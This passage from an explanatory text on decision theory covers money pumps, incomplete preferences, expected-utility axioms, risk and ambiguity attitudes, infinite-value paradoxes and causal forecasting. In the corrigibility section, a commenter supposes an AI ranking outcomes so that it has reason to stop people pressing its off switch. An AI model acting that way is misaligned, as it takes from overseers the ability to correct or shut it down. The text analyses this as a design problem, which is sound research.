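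The same policy doesn't work for the pizza eater. After they trade mushroom for pineapple, the policy requires them to refuse onion, because they like onion less than mushroom. But they prefer onion to pineapple, so the policy conflicts with their preference. This is why money pumps are a much stronger argument against cycles than against gaps. Even with gaps, the policy works only if the agent remembers what it turned down. A person holding the album who had forgotten the first swap could still lose the dollar.

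An option that nothing beats is at least as good as every other option if preferences are complete and transitive, but not necessarily if they have gaps. Among the egg with a dollar, the egg alone and the album, nothing beats the egg with a dollar or the album, but neither of these is at least as good as the other. The agent can reasonably take either one and should never take the egg alone. With finitely many options and no cycle in strict preferences, there is always at least one option that nothing beats, because an agent that keeps moving to something it prefers must eventually run out of improvements. The pizza cycle has no such option, because some other slice beats whichever one the person picks.

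### Several values at once

Gaps often arise because an agent cares about several things and has no fixed rate of exchange between them. Suppose frost is certain and the grower now cares about how much of the crop survives and how long they sleep, leaving money aside:

| Action | Crop saved | Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 8 hours |
| Run sprinklers | 50% | 6 hours |
| Light heaters | 100% | 1 hour |

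Suppose a grower prefers one action to another only when it is at least as good for both the crop and sleep, and better for one of them. This grower has no preference among these three actions and prefers no other option to any of them. To choose among the three, the grower has to decide how to weigh the crop against sleep.

One way to rank the actions is to weight sleep against the crop. If an hour of sleep is worth w percentage points of crop, the actions score 8w, 50 + 6w and 100 + w. The heaters are best when w is below 10, the sprinklers when it is between 10 and 25, and doing nothing when it is above 25. Under lexical priority for the crop, the heaters are best however little sleep they allow. If the grower instead sets a threshold of saving at least 40% of the crop and then maximises sleep, the sprinklers are best. All three rules produce complete and transitive rankings, but a threshold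 makes small differences near it very important. This grower would give up seven hours of sleep to save 40% of the crop instead of 39%, but none to save 41% instead of 40%.

Yudkowsky argues that an agent with several values should behave as if it traded them off at consistent rates. In his fruit example, Alice begins with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for less. He makes the same argument about a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life but turns down ten dialysis machines that cost $100,000 and save three lives each, moving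 the money would save 29 more people. An administrator who has made every such improvement acts as if each life had a consistent price, even if they refuse to put a price on a life.

Yudkowsky adds that large, indivisible options complicate this result, as the grower's choice shows. Suppose the sprinklers saved only 30% of the crop and allowed only four hours of sleep. Neither of the other actions is better in both respects, so the sprinklers are not dominated, and a grower with a threshold of 25% would still choose them. But no weight on sleep makes the sprinklers the best option, because they beat the heaters only if w is above about 23 and beat doing nothing only if w is below 7.5.

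The argument for consistent weights is stronger when the choice recurs and only the totals matter. Over two nights, lighting the heaters once and doing nothing once saves the equivalent of one crop and allows nine hours of sleep. Running the sprinklers twice saves the equivalent of 60% of a crop and allows eight hours. The threshold rule now leads to a dominated strategy, although it didn't on a single night.

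### The dispute over coherence theorems

Yudkowsky concludes from examples like these that if an agent avoids dominated strategies, which waste something it wants, we can describe it as having consistent utilities and probabilities. Writers on AI call such results coherence theorems, and Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives the same general form for preference orderings. As Bales explains in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the inference matters to them because it appears to predict how very capable AI systems will behave before anyone has built them. Such systems would avoid exploitation, so they would act as if they maximised expected utility. Yudkowsky's demonstrations are not mathematical proofs, and he describes them as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

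Thornley objects that the theorems people cite do not support this conclusion. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms, including completeness, have an expected-utility representation, but it does not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, in which a bookmaker offers bets that guarantee the agent a loss, involve exploitation but constrain only the agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects undominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. It does not cover agents with preferential gaps, which can avoid exploitation anyway by following Thornley's policy.

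A commenter replied that every theorem has assumptions and supplied a small coherence theorem of their own. Suppose an agent has a fixed price it would pay to move from any situation to any other, where a negative price means it would have to be paid to move. Suppose also that no round trip ever costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from the first situation to the second and from the second to the third, then it would demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Otherwise those three moves would form a money pump. The commenter pointed out that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only cycles of strict preference.

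Ruling out cycles is weaker than establishing transitivity. Suppose someone doesn't mind swapping C for B or B for A, but would pay a cent to swap A for C. If they are indifferent in Thornley's sense, they will make each of the first two swaps for a tenth of a cent, and they lose 0.8 cents over a full round. If they have gaps instead, a tenth of a cent may not persuade them to make the first swap, and then they lose nothing. Thornley agrees with Gustafsson, who wrote a 2022 book of money-pump arguments, that a money-pump argument for full transitivity requires completeness.

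By the end of the exchange, the two agreed on the mathematics. Agents with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility to be sure of avoiding dominated strategies, but an agent can avoid those strategies without having complete preferences. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or had only left an assumption unstated, as people usually do when stating a theorem in plain English. Either way, the omission matters for predicting how an agent will act, because completeness is the assumption a capable agent could most easily do without.

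Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, raises a separate problem that remains even if preferences are complete. Any agent's behaviour, however pointless, maximises some utility function over histories of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the function that assigns 1 to every history in which the robot does exactly what it would in fact do, and 0 to every other history. An observer who knows only that an agent maximises some utility function over histories therefore cannot predict anything about what it will do. Shah argues against the claim that intelligence alone implies goal-directed behaviour. He separately treats the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems.

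AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the point with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted the trip, although the airline could claim it was a money pump because the traveller is back at the start with less money. AI Impacts still thinks that coherence arguments push agents towards pursuing goals.

One answer to Shah is that Yudkowsky never allowed utilities over arbitrary histories in his examples. He assumes that the person wants certain toppings and would rather keep the cent, which makes the cycle wasteful. That assumption needs separate support, which training can sometimes provide. If developers score a system on its results and keep the versions that score well, they will tend to discard versions that waste effort on such cycles. But the conclusion then depends on how the developers trained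 the system as well as on the mathematics of coherence.

### What counts as an outcome

Much of this dispute depends on how outcomes are described. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, replaces the pizza eater with a customer who cares nothing for pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. This customer makes the same swaps, but each cent buys a little entertainment. The swaps count as a loss if the outcome includes only the customer's final slice and remaining money, but not necessarily if it includes the whole evening.

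Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states, which depend only on how the world is after a course of action ends, from preferences that can also depend on what happens along the way. He applies the distinction to corrigibility. A corrigible AI system lets people switch it off or change its goals, repairs its off switch if it breaks, and does not try to influence whether they use it. He suggests that an AI could separately score how well each plan fits the ideas "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then combine the two scores, perhaps with a weighted average.

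Whether humans stay in control depends on the whole course of events, not just the final state. If a plan were judged only by whether humans are in control at the end, one that took control away from them now and returned it much later would score well. Byrnes concedes that an AI concerned only with future paperclips would make more of them, and he leaves open whether a system could learn the idea of human control reliably enough.

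A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that even whole histories leave out what would have happened if people had acted differently. People who want to be able to switch off an AI want it to be the case that the AI would stop if they pressed the switch, whether or not they ever press it. Suppose the AI ranks histories in which nobody presses the switch first, those in which someone presses it and the AI stops second, and those in which someone presses it and the AI keeps running last. The AI then has a reason to prevent people from pressing the switch.

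*Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea, 2025) gives an example of a person who cares about what would have happened. You are arguing with your friend Barbara and have decided to leave the room. You want to slam the door if she would have shouted at you had you stayed, and to leave quietly if she wouldn't have. If a consequence is only the sequence of things people actually do, slamming the door has the same consequence in both cases, so your choice doesn't depend on consequences alone. If a consequence also includes what Barbara would have done, slamming the door has a different consequence in each case, and you count as a consequentialist. Perea follows the economist Peter Hammond, who held that consequences should include everything the decision maker might care about.

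That rule makes it easy to count almost any choice as consequentialist reasoning. Suppose the grower promised a neighbour not to run a noisy pump and keeps the promise without considering how the night will turn out. We can redescribe this as a preference for outcomes in which the grower breaks no promise. The description of an outcome has to include who breaks a promise as well as how many promises are broken. Otherwise, it wouldn't fit a grower who refuses to break one promise even to stop five other people from breaking theirs.

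The same method can remove any apparent cycle. If the description of an outcome includes earlier swaps, a mushroom slice after three swaps is a different outcome from a mushroom slice before any, so no sequence of choices could show that someone's preferences are intransitive. To test for intransitivity, an observer has to decide what counts as the same outcome before watching the choices. The restaurant could test Byrnes's customer by letting people exchange slices at a counter for a cent. Someone with cyclic tastes in pizza would keep paying, while someone who enjoyed tormenting the waiter would stop.

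## Ranking actions when the outcome is uncertain

Ranking the outcomes is not enough to choose an action when the agent doesn't know which outcome will follow. At a frost probability of 0.1, a grower who compares actions by the average money they yield does nothing, while a more cautious grower, who compares them by the average square root of money, runs the sprinklers. The two growers rank the outcomes in the same order, but they differ in how much better they think one outcome is than another.

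We can measure an agent's utilities by asking which gambles it would accept in place of a sure outcome. We assign a dead crop a utility of 0 and a full crop, worth 100, a utility of 1, then offer the agent a choice between a certain 60 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability q and otherwise nothing. The grower who averages money is indifferent at q = 0.6, so for them 60 has a utility of 0.6. The cautious grower is indifferent at about q = 0.77. A person is risk-averse if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. For example, the cautious grower would give up an even chance of 100 or nothing, which averages 50, for any sure amount above 25.

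### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

This measurement assumes that people rank gambles by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that assumption from conditions on preferences among lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each of several outcomes, and its prizes can be further lotteries. Demski lists four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes. The other two are:

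- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≿ B exactly when "A with probability p, otherwise C" is at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise C".

The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries L and M,

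L ≿ M exactly when Σ L(o) × u(o) ≥ Σ M(o) × u(o),

where L(o) and M(o) are the probabilities of outcome o. The preferences fix u except for its zero and its unit.

The proof uses the same gambles as the measurement. If there are finitely many outcomes, continuity implies that each outcome o is as good as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Let u(o) be the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence lets the agent replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble without making the lottery better or worse. Only the best and worst outcomes then remain, and the total probability of the best one is Σ L(o) × u(o). Independence also implies that a higher probability of the best outcome is better, so the agent ranks lotteries by this sum. For the cautious grower at p = 0.1, running the sprinklers is as good as a 91.7% chance of a full crop, while doing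 nothing gives a 90% chance.

Completeness and transitivity allow all the lotteries to be ranked. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that no probability can compensate for them. Someone who would refuse even the smallest risk of death for any amount of money violates this axiom, but people who say they would refuse often accept a small risk of death when they drive across town to save a few dollars.

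The independence axiom makes the agent rank lotteries by averaging the utilities of their possible outcomes. The argument for it uses a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, you get A or B, whichever you chose beforehand, and if it lands tails, you get C. Your choice matters only if the coin lands heads, so C gives you no reason to change your mind between A and B. Without independence, an agent could judge a lottery as a whole, for instance by giving extra weight to its worst prize.

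### Deriving the probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but the grower has to estimate the probability of frost. Savage showed that choices can reveal probabilities as well as utilities. Suppose the grower can bet either on frost or on drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, with the same prize for winning either bet. A grower who prefers to bet on frost when 29 balls are red, and on the urn when 31 are, assigns frost a probability between 0.29 and 0.31. An urn with more balls would narrow the range.

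Such bets reveal a probability only if the grower's preferences satisfy several conditions. One is that the size of the prize must not affect which event the grower prefers to bet on. Another is that the grower must compare two actions only by the states in which their outcomes differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), this second condition is the main reason the probabilities are additive.

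The sure-thing principle is the idea behind the condition that outcomes shared by two actions should not affect their ranking. In *The sure-thing principle* (Savage, 2012), a businessman is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it without knowing. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage used the name only for an informal idea that motivates two of his postulates. One is the condition about shared outcomes, and the other requires an outcome to be worth the same in every state.

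Savage proved from these and a few further axioms that the agent is indifferent between any two actions that give each outcome the same probability. Each action can therefore be treated as a lottery over outcomes. Preferences among these lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the utilities follow from their theorem.

Savage's theorem requires each outcome to have the same value in every state, but a grower who has just lost a crop may need a prize badly and may prefer to bet on frost for that reason alone. We can avoid this problem by including the condition of the crop in the outcome. But the theorem also requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an action that leaves the crop frozen on a night without frost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that some philosophers consider such nonsensical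 acts the main problem with the result. The theorem also does not prove that the agent holds the derived beliefs, since a grower could choose as if frost had a probability of 0.3 while believing something else.

### Choosing without probabilities

A grower who distrusts probabilities can use a criterion that doesn't need them. Maximin means choosing the action with the best worst case. Minimax regret, which Savage suggested, means choosing the action with the smallest possible regret, where regret is the value lost by taking one action when another would have done better. On a night without frost, the best result is 100, so the sprinklers leave a regret of 10. In a frost, the best result is 60, and their regret is 20. The table compares both criteria with the average at a frost probability of 0.1:

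| Action | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | **90** | 0 | 60 |
| Run sprinklers | 85 | 40 | **20** |
| Light heaters | 60 | **60** | 40 |

Each criterion favours a different action. Ranking actions by their average monetary payoff works well when the same choice comes up many times and the grower can survive the losses. Over 1,000 independent nights, doing nothing would bring in about 5 more per night than running the sprinklers. But if a single frost would bankrupt the grower, they may not stay in business for 1,000 nights. Expected utility can account for this by giving bankruptcy a very low utility.

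Maximin guarantees the grower at least 60. It makes most sense against an opponent who will choose the state that hurts you most, and the statistician Abraham Wald thought it generally reasonable when the probabilities are unknown. But the weather is not an opponent, and a grower who uses maximin lights the heaters even when the chance of frost is one in a million, giving up 40 on almost every night.

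With minimax regret, the grower is never more than 20 short of what they could have had. But the choice can depend on an option that the grower turns down. Suppose an insurer offers a policy that costs 50 and pays 150 in a frost. Buying it and otherwise doing nothing yields 50 without frost and 100 with it. The largest regrets are now 100 for doing nothing, 60 for the sprinklers, 40 for the heaters and 50 for the insurance. The offer makes the grower switch from the sprinklers to the heaters, even though they don't buy the insurance. Someone who cares about missed opportunities can defend the switch, since the insurance adds one, but it is harder to defend for someone who only wants a good crop.

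### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Maximin takes only the worst outcome into account, and expected utility weights that outcome by its probability. Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent may also care about "global" properties of an action, such as how bad its worst outcome is. An example from the economist Maurice Allais suggests that many people do. A person draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100, with these prizes:

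| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that most people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 but gamble 4 to gamble 3. No utilities fit both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be larger than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller. The two pairs differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay. Both gambles in a pair pay the same on those tickets, so under the sure-thing principle that prize should not affect the choice.

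In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, 17 of 29 people had both preferences. Collins's *Anomalies in expected utility theory* describes a later experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman with smaller sums. In that experiment, 82% of participants chose a certain $2,400 over a gamble worth $2,409 on average, which offered a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing.

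These results show how people choose, but not whether they should choose that way. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* sets out the possible responses: call the preferences irrational, redescribe the outcomes, or reject expected utility theory. To illustrate redescription, someone who draws ticket 1 in gamble 2 wins nothing and knows they turned down a guaranteed million. If the outcome includes their disappointment at this, the preferences no longer conflict with the theory. But as with cyclic preferences, this defence needs independent evidence, in this case that the person would be disappointed.

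Buchak instead rejects expected utility. Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For an action with two outcomes, in which the better one has probability q, the score is

u(worse) + r(q) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that if r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², the agent gives less weight to uncertain improvements. At a frost probability of 0.15, with utility equal to money, doing nothing averages 85 and running the sprinklers averages 82.5. With the squared weights, doing nothing scores 72.3 and running the sprinklers scores 40 + 0.7225 × 50 = 76.1. A grower who uses these weights switches to the sprinklers at a frost probability of about 0.11 instead of 0.2, and to the heaters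 at about 0.37 instead of 0.6.

The same weights reproduce the Allais preferences. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, gamble 1 scores 1 and gamble 2 scores 0.9901, while gamble 3 scores 0.0121 and gamble 4 scores 0.02. Buchak's theory can therefore represent attitudes that expected utility cannot, including a special concern for certainty independent of how much a person values money.

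An agent with these preferences can still waste money. Suppose the person takes gamble 1 and then learns that their ticket is between 1 and 11. They can keep a sure million, which scores 1, or swap it for a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which scores 2 × (10/11)² = 1.65. They would pay a fee to swap. If the ticket is 12 or higher, they keep the million. Overall, they get gamble 2 minus a possible fee, when they could have chosen gamble 2 at the start and paid no fee. As with money pumps, someone who can commit to a plan avoids the loss.

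Another objection is that even a sure million is a gamble, because nobody knows how the money will affect the rest of their life. If the outcomes include that uncertainty, gamble 1 no longer offers a certain result, and risk-weighted expected utility may not favour it. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) responds to critics of how the theory treats the Allais preferences and bets that guarantee a loss.

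### When the forecast is a range

The grower has so far had a single probability of frost. Suppose the evidence supports only a range from 0.1 to 0.5. The averages at each end are:

| Action | Frost probability 0.1 | Frost probability 0.5 | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Run sprinklers | 85 | 65 | **65** |
| Light heaters | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The sprinklers beat the heaters at every probability in the range. Doing nothing beats the sprinklers when the probability is below 0.2 but is worse when it is above 0.2. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards for such cases. It is "objectively rational" to choose one action over another if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. This standard ranks the sprinklers above the heaters but does not rank the sprinklers against doing nothing. It is "subjectively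 rational" to choose the action with the higher minimum expected utility. This second standard can rank any two actions, and it favours the sprinklers.

One argument for using a range of probabilities comes from an example that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. Urn A has 50 of each, and you don't know the mixture in urn B. You win $100 if you correctly guess the colour of the ball you draw. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to draw from urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B explains this preference. If you would rather bet on black from urn A, you must think the probability of black from urn B is below 0.5. The same reasoning puts red below 0.5, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

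*On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) observes that if we accept Savage's axioms, the probability of an election result and the probability of heads in a fair coin toss are the same kind of thing. A person would then have to treat an urn with an unknown mixture of balls like one with a known mixture. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argues that many reasonable people don't want to conform to the axioms, and that their behaviour is still "deliberate and orderly".

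*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gave a rule that fits these choices. The agent has a set of probability distributions and ranks each action by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the proportion of black balls in urn B could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest expected payoff from betting on either colour in that urn is $30. A bet on urn A has an expected payoff of $50, so the rule ranks that bet higher.

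Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms show where the lowest-average rule differs from expected utility. Suppose you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on from urn B. Your chance of winning is then 0.5 whatever the urn contains, so tossing the coin is better than betting directly on either colour. Full independence forbids this preference, because it requires a mixture of two equally good bets to be no better than either. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when each action is mixed with an outcome that is the same in every state. They add uncertainty aversion, the axiom that a mixture of two equally good actions is at least as good as either. The other axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity and the condition that an action at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. Preferences satisfy all these axioms exactly when the lowest-average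 rule represents them for some set of distributions and some utility function.

The rule reduces to expected utility when the set contains a single distribution. If the frost probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the rule becomes maximin and the grower lights the heaters. Between these extremes, the rule can be too pessimistic. Frost never benefits the grower, so only the highest probability in the range affects the choice. A range from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore leads to the same choice as a probability of 0.5, however much evidence suggests that the true figure is near 0.1. Ellsberg thought people were less pessimistic than this, acting as if the worst outcomes were only somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest.

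An agent that follows the rule also has to evaluate its bets together. Suppose it holds a bet on black and a bet on red from urn B, so it is certain to win $100. If it considers each bet separately, it may pay a dollar to exchange each for the corresponding bet on urn A, and it is then certain to end up with $98. If it considers them together, it will refuse, because exchanging only one lowers its guaranteed average from $100 to $80. To avoid the loss, it has to remember every other bet it holds whenever someone offers it a new one.

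### Infra-Bayesianism

An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, and the usual performance guarantees assume that the true environment is on the list. An agent much smaller than its environment can't satisfy this assumption, just as the grower can't store an exact model of the atmosphere. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa) presents infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel that uses sets of distributions, as a way to handle this problem.

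A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism can leave part of the environment unspecified. For example, the grower might accept that frost never follows a cloudy evening but make no assumption about clear ones. This hypothesis corresponds to the set of all distributions in which the probability of frost is 0 after a cloudy evening and can take any value after a clear one. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set. If the true environment is in the set, the policy will achieve at least that utility on average. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* notes that the theory's basic objects, infradistributions, are more general than such sets.

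Ranking actions by their worst-case average can leave the agent with no way to choose between them. If the set includes a distribution in which a meteor is certain to destroy the farm, every action has a worst-case average of 0. If instead the chance of a meteor is at most 1%, each worst-case average falls by 1% and the order stays the same. The agent can therefore choose sensibly if it has an upper bound on the probability of an unavoidable disaster, but the ranking method doesn't provide that bound.

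### Infinite averages

Expected utility itself can fail to give a usable answer when utilities have no upper limit. In the St Petersburg game, which goes back to a problem that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on flip n, the player wins $2ⁿ. The average is

(1/2) × 2 + (1/4) × 4 + (1/8) × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Someone who averages money should therefore pay any price to play, although they will win only $2 half the time. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that few people would pay even $25, an estimate that many commentators accept according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*.

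The mathematician Gabriel Cramér suggested in 1728 that the utility of money might grow like its square root. The game is then worth the same as a sure $5.83. But Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the prize is $4ⁿ, its square root is 2ⁿ and the average utility is infinite again. Modern versions state the prize as 2ⁿ units of utility.

No real bank could pay every prize. If the bank has 2³⁰ dollars, a little over a billion, and pays out everything it has when the coin takes longer than 30 flips, the average payout is only $31. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that the average is still infinite if there is any chance above zero that the offer is genuine. If the grower thinks there is even a one in a trillion chance that lighting the heaters will lead to such a game, and a smaller chance that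 running the sprinklers will, both actions have infinite expected utility and the formula can't rank them.

When two options both have infinite average payoffs, we can sometimes rank them by averaging the differences between their payoffs. In Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game, every prize is one unit larger than in the St Petersburg game, so the average difference is 1 and Petrograd is better. This method fails when one game includes a chance to play the St Petersburg game after two flips and the other includes it only after three, because we would have to subtract infinity from infinity.

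Some games have no average payoff, not even an infinite one. In the Pasadena game, if the first heads comes on flip n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. The terms add up to about 0.69 in that order, but reordering them can produce any total. Listing the payoffs in a different order doesn't change the game, so we have no reason to prefer one total.

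Unlimited utilities also cause trouble when every average is finite. Suppose a stranger asks the grower for the whole crop and promises 10¹⁵ units of utility in return. If the grower thinks the stranger has a one-in-a-trillion chance of keeping the promise, handing over the crop has an average utility of 1,000, far more than any way of protecting it. If the chance is one in 100 trillion, the average is only 10. The choice depends on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of 100, and the stranger can always offset a lower probability by promising more.

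### Limiting utilities or ignoring small probabilities

One solution is to put an upper limit on utility. If no prize can be worth more than 1,024 units, the St Petersburg game is worth 11 units on average. Some economists, including Kenneth Arrow, have argued that a rational agent's utilities must have such a limit. The continuity axiom partly supports this view. It rules out prizes of infinite value, because any chance of winning one, however small, would beat every ordinary prize. But the theorem for lotteries with finitely many outcomes still allows utilities to grow without limit. We need an upper limit only if the agent must also rank games with infinitely many prizes. Someone who thinks the St Petersburg game is infinitely valuable can instead reject continuity.

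A limit makes the agent very cautious near the top. An agent that has 1,000 units out of a possible 1,024 would refuse any bet with an even chance of losing 25, because the most it could gain is 24. If the units represent lives saved, it would refuse a coin flip between saving a billion more and losing 25. The agent also needs a reason to set the limit at 1,024 rather than a million, and its choices about rare, enormous prizes will depend on that limit.

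The alternative is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, because that is about the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within the next day, and such a man ignores it. With that threshold, the St Petersburg game is worth about $13. But any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, and some order is certain to come up. Whether a probability falls below the threshold therefore depends on how finely we divide the outcomes.

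Buchak's squared weights shrink small probabilities but don't reduce them to zero. For someone whose utility equals money, they give the original St. Petersburg game a value of $3, but the value is infinite again if the prizes are $4ⁿ. Buchak therefore also has to accept that some probabilities are too small to matter.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose the grower has 1,000 heaters, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of starting a fire. Under Buffon's threshold, the grower would ignore each of these risks, although the chance of at least one fire is about 5%. Nicholas Smith (2014) avoids this by letting the threshold vary between decisions, so that a grower who lights all the heaters at once can count the combined risk. He argues that decisions never require infinite precision, so for each one there is some probability low enough to ignore. His proposal permits agents to ignore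 small probabilities but doesn't require it, so an agent that counts them all may still pay a fortune to play the St Petersburg game. Yoaav Isaacs (2016) showed that the proposal, combined with another principle Smith accepts, can also lead an agent to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

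## Forecasting what would happen if an action were taken

The formula for expected utility uses a forecast, P(o | a), which is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. A statistician would normally read P(o | a) as the share of cases with outcome o among those in which someone took action a. The two values can be very different.

### Observing an action and taking one

Suppose the grower is considering some cheap heaters, weaker than the ones in the earlier examples. Other growers in the valley have kept a record of 100 nights:

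| Type of night | Heated nights | Of these, with damage | Unheated nights | Of these, with damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 27 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Mild | 3 | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| All | 30 | 9 | 70 | 3 |

Frost damage followed 30% of the heated nights and only 4% of the unheated ones. Someone who hears that a neighbour lit the heaters last night can use these figures to judge how likely the neighbour is to have lost fruit, but they would mislead a grower deciding whether to light heaters. The other growers lit theirs mostly when it was cold, and only cold nights cause damage. Statisticians call this confounding, because the cold affects both the action and the outcome, so the two go together whether or not one causes the other.

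To forecast the effect of heating every night, the grower should take the damage rate for heated nights of each type and weight it by how common that type of night is:

P(damage | do(heat)) = P(damage | heat, cold) × P(cold) + P(damage | heat, mild) × P(mild) = 1/3 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.1.

The same calculation for never heating gives 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. Heating every night would therefore cut damage from 30% of nights to 10%, although damage in the record was about seven times as common on heated nights as on unheated ones.

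Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the general form of both calculations. If s is a hidden state that may influence both the action and the outcome, then

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | s, a) × P(s), and

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | s, a) × P(s | a).

Only the weights differ, because cold nights make up 30% of all nights but 90% of heated ones. Using 0.9 in place of 0.3 brings back the misleading figure of 30%. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention, which sets the action from outside, regardless of what usually causes it. In a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, an intervention deletes the arrows that lead into the action. Here it deletes the arrow from cold to heating but keeps the arrows from cold to damage and from heating to damage.

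This adjustment works only if s covers every common cause. If growers whose land lies in frost hollows also used heaters more often, the record would have to show which land was in a hollow and which was on a slope. The grower also has to measure the cold before anyone lights a heater. Heaters work by raising the temperature among the trees, so comparing nights that had the same temperature after the heaters were lit would hide their benefit. Each combination of state and action also needs some examples, and the claim that unheated cold nights always bring damage rests on only three such nights.

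Choosing by average effect can also miss a better policy. Heating prevents no damage on mild nights, so a grower who heats only on cold ones gets the same 10% damage rate while using fuel on 30 nights instead of 100. Sjölander (2026) makes a similar point about people in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. If an act benefits 60% of a population and harms the rest, everyone who relies on the population average would choose it, while accurate individual forecasts would let the other 40% abstain.

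### Three ways to compute the forecast

Other growers' choices were evidence about the weather. An agent's own choice can also be evidence about things it doesn't cause, and decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should consider that evidence.

Evidential decision theory uses P(o | a), conditioned also on everything else the agent knows. It does not imply that the grower should leave the heaters off. A grower who has read the thermometer already knows that tonight is cold, and on cold nights damage occurred a third of the time when the heaters were lit and every time when they were not. Once the grower knows the temperature, the choice to light the heaters provides no further evidence about the weather.

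Causal decision theory uses P(o | do(a)), the probability of outcome o if the agent were to take action a. The agent supposes that its action and its effects change, and holds everything else fixed.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed as an alternative to causal and evidential decision theory, treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure. The agent imagines that the procedure gives a different output and that everything depending on the output changes too, including its own action, the actions of any exact copies and the predictions of anyone who has worked out what the procedure will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both add 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them if both are working.

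The three theories agree whenever the action is correlated only with things it causes. The standard case where they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

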